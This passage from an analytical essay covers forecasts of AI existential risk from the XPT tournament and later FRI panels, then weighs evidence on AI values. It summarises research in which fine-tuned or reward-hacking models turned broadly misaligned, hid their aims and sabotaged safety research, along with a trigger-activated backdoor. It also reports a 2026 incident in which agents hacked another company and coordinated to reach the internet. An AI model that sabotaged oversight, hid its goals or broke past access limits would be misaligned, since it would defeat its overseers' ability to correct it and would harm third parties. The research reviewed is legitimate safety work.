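No concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had come to think good values were easier to specify. Public attention and policy accounted for up to 38 of the 55 percentage points by which these participants' forecasts fell combined. (FRI gives the individual forecasts but not these sums.) One participant went from 60% to 30% within two months because they had come to think people were more likely to coordinate to slow or stop AI research. The arguments about AI goals in the same study had much smaller effects.

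The participant whose forecast fell from 65% to 55% did change their mind about what an AI with bad values might do. They now put about 10% on a takeover that left humanity alive, perhaps because the AI needed time to use up the Earth's resources or kept people to trade to distant aliens. The AI still has the wrong values in these scenarios, so the participant changed their view of the harm that follows, not of how hard it is to get values right. The drop also depends heavily on FRI's definition of existential catastrophe, which would not count such a takeover.

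Some skeptics changed their forecasts by thinking about forecasting itself. The skeptic whose forecast was 0.000001% told a colleague that there was perhaps an even chance of revising it in the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic then concluded that the current forecast must be too low and raised it tenfold, without any new belief about AI. This reasoning is sound because a forecast should already equal the average of the forecasts a person expects to hold later.

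Only two skeptics gave reasons to do with an AI's goals. One, who went from 0.4% to 1.1%, had come to think it more likely that an AI would have no connection to people, or would learn and magnify human aggression and exploitation. The second possibility contradicts Dean's hope that learning from human data would make AI kind. This skeptic also feared that a period when AIs were gaining control but were not yet clearly superior might lead to conflict, as the rise of a new power sometimes does between states. Beliefs about AI values could therefore change a skeptic's forecast, but even after nearly tripling, this one was still far below the concerned group's median of 20%.

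The other skeptic raised their estimate of the risk from instrumental convergence to 4% after talking with someone who was more worried than the skeptic had expected. They later lowered their overall forecast to 2%, after reconsidering how many events would have to occur in sequence and because they expected new rules to slow AI by ending the open sharing of research.

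## Resolved forecasts and the behaviour of AI systems as tests

Some of the tournament's forecasts have been resolved since 2022, and AI systems have begun to do things that participants could only speculate about. Most of the AI forecasts that can now be checked were about AI capabilities. A forecaster could have been badly wrong about those and still be right about the values AI systems would have.

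### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and found that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

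Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. FRI gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures:

| Measure of AI progress | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
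| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, about three years after the tournament, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Rosenberg and colleagues note that superforecasters had expected the first gold in 2035 and experts in 2030.

Someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should now trust the experts somewhat more about AI progress. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the rapid improvement of language models probably explains all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and the average probabilities favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. (These ratios come from FRI's percentages but are not FRI's own.)

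The experts may also have done better on AI because they expected new technology of every kind to advance quickly. Experts overestimated progress in green technology by more than superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. However, the climate forecasts probably came largely from different experts than the AI forecasts did, so this explanation is only a possibility.

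Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, and about quantities that change slowly. This gives some support to the skeptics' habit of expecting slow change generally, but that habit would have produced poor forecasts on the AI questions.

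FRI then tested whether more accurate forecasters held different views of long-run risk. It sorted participants into four groups by how well their short-run forecasts matched actual outcomes, and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. By contrast, in the tournament's reciprocal scoring, people who predicted their colleagues' opinions well gave lower estimates of risk.

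The test's questions ranged from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, so a participant could score well while being badly wrong about AI. Even a strong correlation might not have held for forecasts about 2100. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its writers reposted in 2026, goes further, arguing that these probabilities don't come from any validated method and carry no authority by themselves. One of its writers advises FRI on another forecasting project and values that work highly, so the objection is to forecasts of existential risk, not to forecasting in general. FRI's failure to find a correlation supports this objection, which applies as much to a skeptic's 0.1% as to a concerned participant's 20%.

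### Faster progress and the chance of a miss

Faster AI progress than expected most directly affects the arrival step of the chain. The skeptics in the 2023 study already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so even certainty that it would arrive by then would raise their risk forecasts by only a ninth.

Nearer dates are more sensitive. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. Suppose one of them decided that everything would happen fifty years sooner. The forecast for 2050 would then be 0.38%, about thirteen times higher but still only a third of the AI experts' 1.1%. The experts had underestimated progress too, so they would have reason to raise their own figure. (This is an illustration, and no forecaster reported reasoning this way.)

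None of this settles whether an AI's values will be good. A system that solves Olympiad problems might be better at working out what people want, which would make errors in its values less likely. It would also be better at evading correction, which would make any remaining error more dangerous. A superforecaster who underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark in 2022 may have been too pessimistic or too optimistic about values, and the resolved questions can't show which.

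### The 2026 panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began a larger and more regular survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly questions to computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public. According to FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the experts and superforecasters differed little in the first three surveys, and where they did differ, the experts expected more AI progress.

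In the XPT, superforecasters had usually expected AI to advance more slowly than experts did, but by 2026 the groups no longer disagreed much about timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. FRI's definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The 2026 panel's members are not the same people as the XPT's, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

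The panel's most relevant survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about AI catastrophe, smaller disasters, cybercrime, authoritarian government and restrictions on new models. It mentions no question about how hard alignment is or what values AI systems would have.

FRI used the XPT's definition of a catastrophe and asked for forecasts in two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians are strikingly close to the two sides' forecasts in 2022:

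| AI catastrophe by | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Panel experts, slow progress | XPT AI experts, 2022 | Panel experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.35% | 1% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 2% | 12% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, imagining slow progress makes a 2026 expert about as worried as a 2022 superforecaster, and imagining rapid progress makes the same expert about as worried as a 2022 AI expert. Different expectations about AI progress could therefore produce the whole gap in catastrophe forecasts, even between people who agree completely about AI values. (The comparison is an inference from two separate surveys and is not FRI's.)

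This may not be what happened in 2022. The superforecasters may have imagined faster progress than in FRI's slow world and been less worried about it than an expert would be. Beliefs about AI values may also explain part of the difference between forecasts for the two scenarios. Forecasters on both sides wrote that rapid progress is more dangerous because policy and society have less time to adapt. An AI with slightly wrong goals is less dangerous if people have decades to notice and correct them. Someone who thought slight errors were harmless at any speed would have less reason to raise their forecast fivefold for rapid progress.

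In the rapid scenario, powerful AI already exists by 2030, so the experts' 10% must come from the remaining steps of the chain and from misuse. Without misuse, four steps of 56% each give 10%. An expert who is certain that developers will miss could also reach 10% by giving each of the other three steps about 46%. We can't determine from the survey which of these estimates is closer to what the experts believed.

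It is harder to tell whether the gap between superforecasters and experts has changed. In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put the experts' overall forecast of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The XPT's AI experts had given 0.35% and 5%. The fall for 2050 may come from a change in who answered. The XPT's AI medians came from about thirty people, some of whom had chosen to study existential risk, while the newer panel also includes economists and industry figures. The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, so we can't tell from it whether the superforecasters' forecasts also changed.

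Superforecasters were more worried than experts about smaller AI disasters. FRI asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts both gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. They mostly expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks, with military systems next. Many of these accidents could happen without an AI that has goals of its own. Superforecasters evidently think AI could be harmful, and any remaining disagreement with the experts is probably about how large the harm could become.

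### What models know about human values

Evidence about values comes mainly from the behaviour of AI systems. When Yudkowsky wrote "Value is Fragile" in 2009, nobody knew how to get anything like a full list of human values into a machine. Language models have changed this. When asked whether one perfect experience repeated forever would make a good future, a modern chatbot readily objects that people would want variety, even though its developers did not have to list boredom as a concern.

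In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 could already judge ordinary outcomes about as well as a sensible person, and that developers could use such judgments as a workable description of what people value. He wrote that anyone who had thought this would be extremely hard should now be more optimistic. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting it to act on them.

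One of the resolved forecasts was about scores on MMLU, a benchmark that includes many questions about which of two described actions most people would consider clearly wrong. Forecasters underestimated these scores, so they may also have slightly underestimated how well AI would learn ordinary moral judgment. But these questions make up only one of MMLU's 57 subjects, and correct answers are evidence that a system knows what most people consider wrong, not that it will act on that knowledge when carrying out a task.

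Wesley made the same distinction in the forum argument about paper clips, where it seemed to him harder to get a system to care about the right things than to specify them. If he was right, progress since 2022 has mostly removed the easier part of the problem. That is still progress, and Dean's hope that AI would absorb human values from human writing was half right, since models have learned a great deal about those values. But human writing covers ordinary moral questions best, so a model that answers them well may still overrate some strange outcome, as in the case of the AI that tampered with its cameras.

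### When a narrow fault spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a small amount of bad training affects a model's good conduct. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a programming request with code containing a security flaw, without telling the user. When asked open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the new model sometimes declared that AI should rule over people, or gave advice that could injure someone. On eight questions the researchers selected, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with almost none from the original model. The rate was much lower on a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance.

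The control experiments are the most informative part because they show that the code itself was not the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would secretly give a user bad code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

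This result doesn't fit either side's view well. Yudkowsky describes human values as a long list of separate parts and thinks a designer is likely to leave one out. But in Betley and colleagues' model, many kinds of conduct got worse together, as if training had changed a single general trait. If the parts of good conduct are linked in this way, developers may not need to specify each one, which would make good conduct easier to achieve than a long list suggests.

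But a package can also go wrong all at once. Grace's argument for tolerance relies on errors in an AI's values being small, and here a narrow fault in training led to large and broad errors. The experiment suggests that the size of a fault in training is a poor guide to the size of the fault in the resulting values. This supports the worry about specification more than the worry about slight errors, because an answer that AI should rule people is not a slight error.

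The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a certain signal. Eve had argued that developers could catch mistakes by checking a random sample of highly rated answers. That check would probably have worked on the original model, which often misbehaved openly, but not on this one unless the sample included answers to prompts with the signal.

Later work made the effect look both more common and easier to repair. The version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases with a more capable model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a pattern of internal activity resembling a villainous character largely controlled the behaviour. Training on a few hundred examples of good conduct was enough to restore the model. In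 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, this is regular correction that takes very little effort, provided that somebody notices the fault and the system doesn't resist.

These researchers all planted the fault. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, came closer to ordinary conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating earned a reward. When the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and hide its aims. In one test, it tried to sabotage research on detecting such behaviour about 12% of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversation but not in longer tasks where it acted autonomously.

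An odd but easy remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. As with the security class, the wider misconduct depended more on how the model interpreted the act than on the act itself.

Skeptics and concerned forecasters can both find support in these results. An ordinary mistake, giving a model a reward it could earn by cheating, led to sabotage, which supports the view that good values are hard to specify. Researchers then found the cause and a partial fix, as James and Eve would have expected. None of the experiments involved a model strong enough to prevent its own correction, which is the kind of model the concerned group feared.

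The effect on a forecast depends on its starting point. In the earlier illustration, a skeptic gives 19% to each of four steps and forecasts 0.12%. If these experiments led the skeptic to double the chance of a miss, the forecast would rise to about 0.23%. A concerned forecaster who already puts the chance of a miss at 69% could raise it by a factor of at most 1.4. Evidence that good values are hard to specify should therefore bring the two sides slightly closer in relative terms.

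### Unauthorised actions in 2026

Until 2026, most evidence of AI systems behaving badly came from experiments designed to find it. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to insider.gr's summary of a *Bloomberg* article, the OpenAI researchers running the test hadn't known about the break-in, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI and METR later reported that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

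The researchers didn't know about the break-in, so the agents were apparently pursuing a goal that nobody had intended, if only as a step towards finishing the test. They broke through another company's security because it was in their way, and they didn't need to be hostile towards Hugging Face to do so.

In terms of the chain, the incident involved a miss and a mild form of conflict. It therefore counts against skeptics who thought that AI would have troublesome goals only if someone gave it "ill intent". It is weaker evidence about extinction, because people discovered what had happened, the agents didn't stop them from responding, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone died. An agent that breaks rules to finish a limited task may also stop once the task is done, as Plakhov expected of AIs with limited goals.

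The concerned group could answer that people noticed only afterwards that the agents were working together. If a developer can miss hundreds of agents doing this in its own test, correction is less dependable than James's comparison with an immune system implies. The agents were also much weaker than the systems the concerned group feared, so either group could have predicted that they would do no lasting harm.

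The response was quicker than many concerned participants had expected in 2023. According to insider.gr, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told staff he was open to slowing development, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei publicly called for a slower pace and outside evaluators.

A skeptic can treat these statements as a sign that people respond to a visible failure. A concerned forecaster can reply that talking about slowing down isn't the same as doing it, and that OpenAI released a new model, Astra, only weeks after disclosing the break-in. OpenAI describes Astra as safer than its earlier models, but an analyst cited by insider.gr says it may also be less transparent, which would make faults harder to notice. Both readings are reasonable, because the episode is evidence that alignment is hard and also that developers feel some pressure to act on the difficulty. The first raises a forecast of risk and the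 second lowers it, and the incident doesn't show which should count for more.

### Where the 2023 cruxes stand

Nearly all of the 2023 cruxes run until 2030, so most remain open. The most important for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The July incident doesn't settle this. Rosenberg and colleagues required evidence of all three abilities, either in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it, and let the evaluators decide what counted as effective. Breaking into a company and coordinating to reach the internet might help a model acquire resources, but neither is the same as copying itself or resisting a shutdown.

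Even if the question resolved yes, much of the disagreement might remain. James, the skeptic who expected extensive guardrails, pointed out that a model might pass "only barely", that it wouldn't have to harm anyone, and that the finding would probably make people work harder on alignment. The reaction to the July incident fits his last point.

The same incident comes closer to resolving another crux, about whether developers would try to disable or destroy their own expensive AI system after it had sought power. FRI's list of qualifying behaviour includes autonomous hacking, so the power-seeking requirement looks satisfied. Whether the other requirement is met depends on what counts as disabling a system. Stopping a group of agents is much milder than destroying the model behind them, and the accounts of the incident don't describe a developer destroying a model.

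The original forecasts are open to the same doubt. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that participants may have imagined different events when they read the same question. Someone who expected dangerous AI would picture a system that fought off a government's attempts to shut it down, while someone who didn't would picture a case that barely met the question's wording. An incident can therefore resolve a crux without changing a participant's mind in the way they predicted.

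The concerned group's most informative question by 2030 was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. One of the five, Nate Soares, is unlikely to do so, since he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky in 2025. If he doesn't, three of the other four would have to. Elsewhere in the field, the head of one of Anthropic's safety teams said publicly in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade, according to insider.gr.

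That also makes it unlikely that anyone has found a theoretical solution to alignment that the concerned group's chosen panel would accept.

The skeptics' most informative question was whether the XPT's median superforecaster in 2030 would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The 2026 panel doesn't directly answer this, because its members were different people and were asked about catastrophe. Superforecasters' earlier dates for general intelligence make an increase more plausible. But even the panel's experts gave catastrophe, defined as the death of a tenth of humanity, only a 10% chance by 2100 if progress is rapid, and extinction is a much narrower outcome. Superforecasters would have to change their minds far more than the panel's results show to reach a median of 5% for extinction.

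The crux closest to resolving yes concerns forecasting skill rather than AI values or danger. FRI asked whether an AI in 2030 would forecast more accurately than the median of a team of ten superforecasters. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters already equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, and that general models are about six months behind. FRI, more cautiously, describes the best models as approaching superforecasters' accuracy. A team's median is also harder to beat than an individual's forecast, since combining forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation in the XPT. If an AI does pass the test, the dispute would hardly change, because the skeptics' median forecast would be 0.20% and the concerned group's 26%.

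AI forecasters might eventually help estimate how likely catastrophe is if alignment fails, a question FRI never asked. That is a conditional forecast, and when FRI tested AI models on conditional questions, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions. Nobody has good evidence that humans make accurate conditional forecasts about the distant future either.
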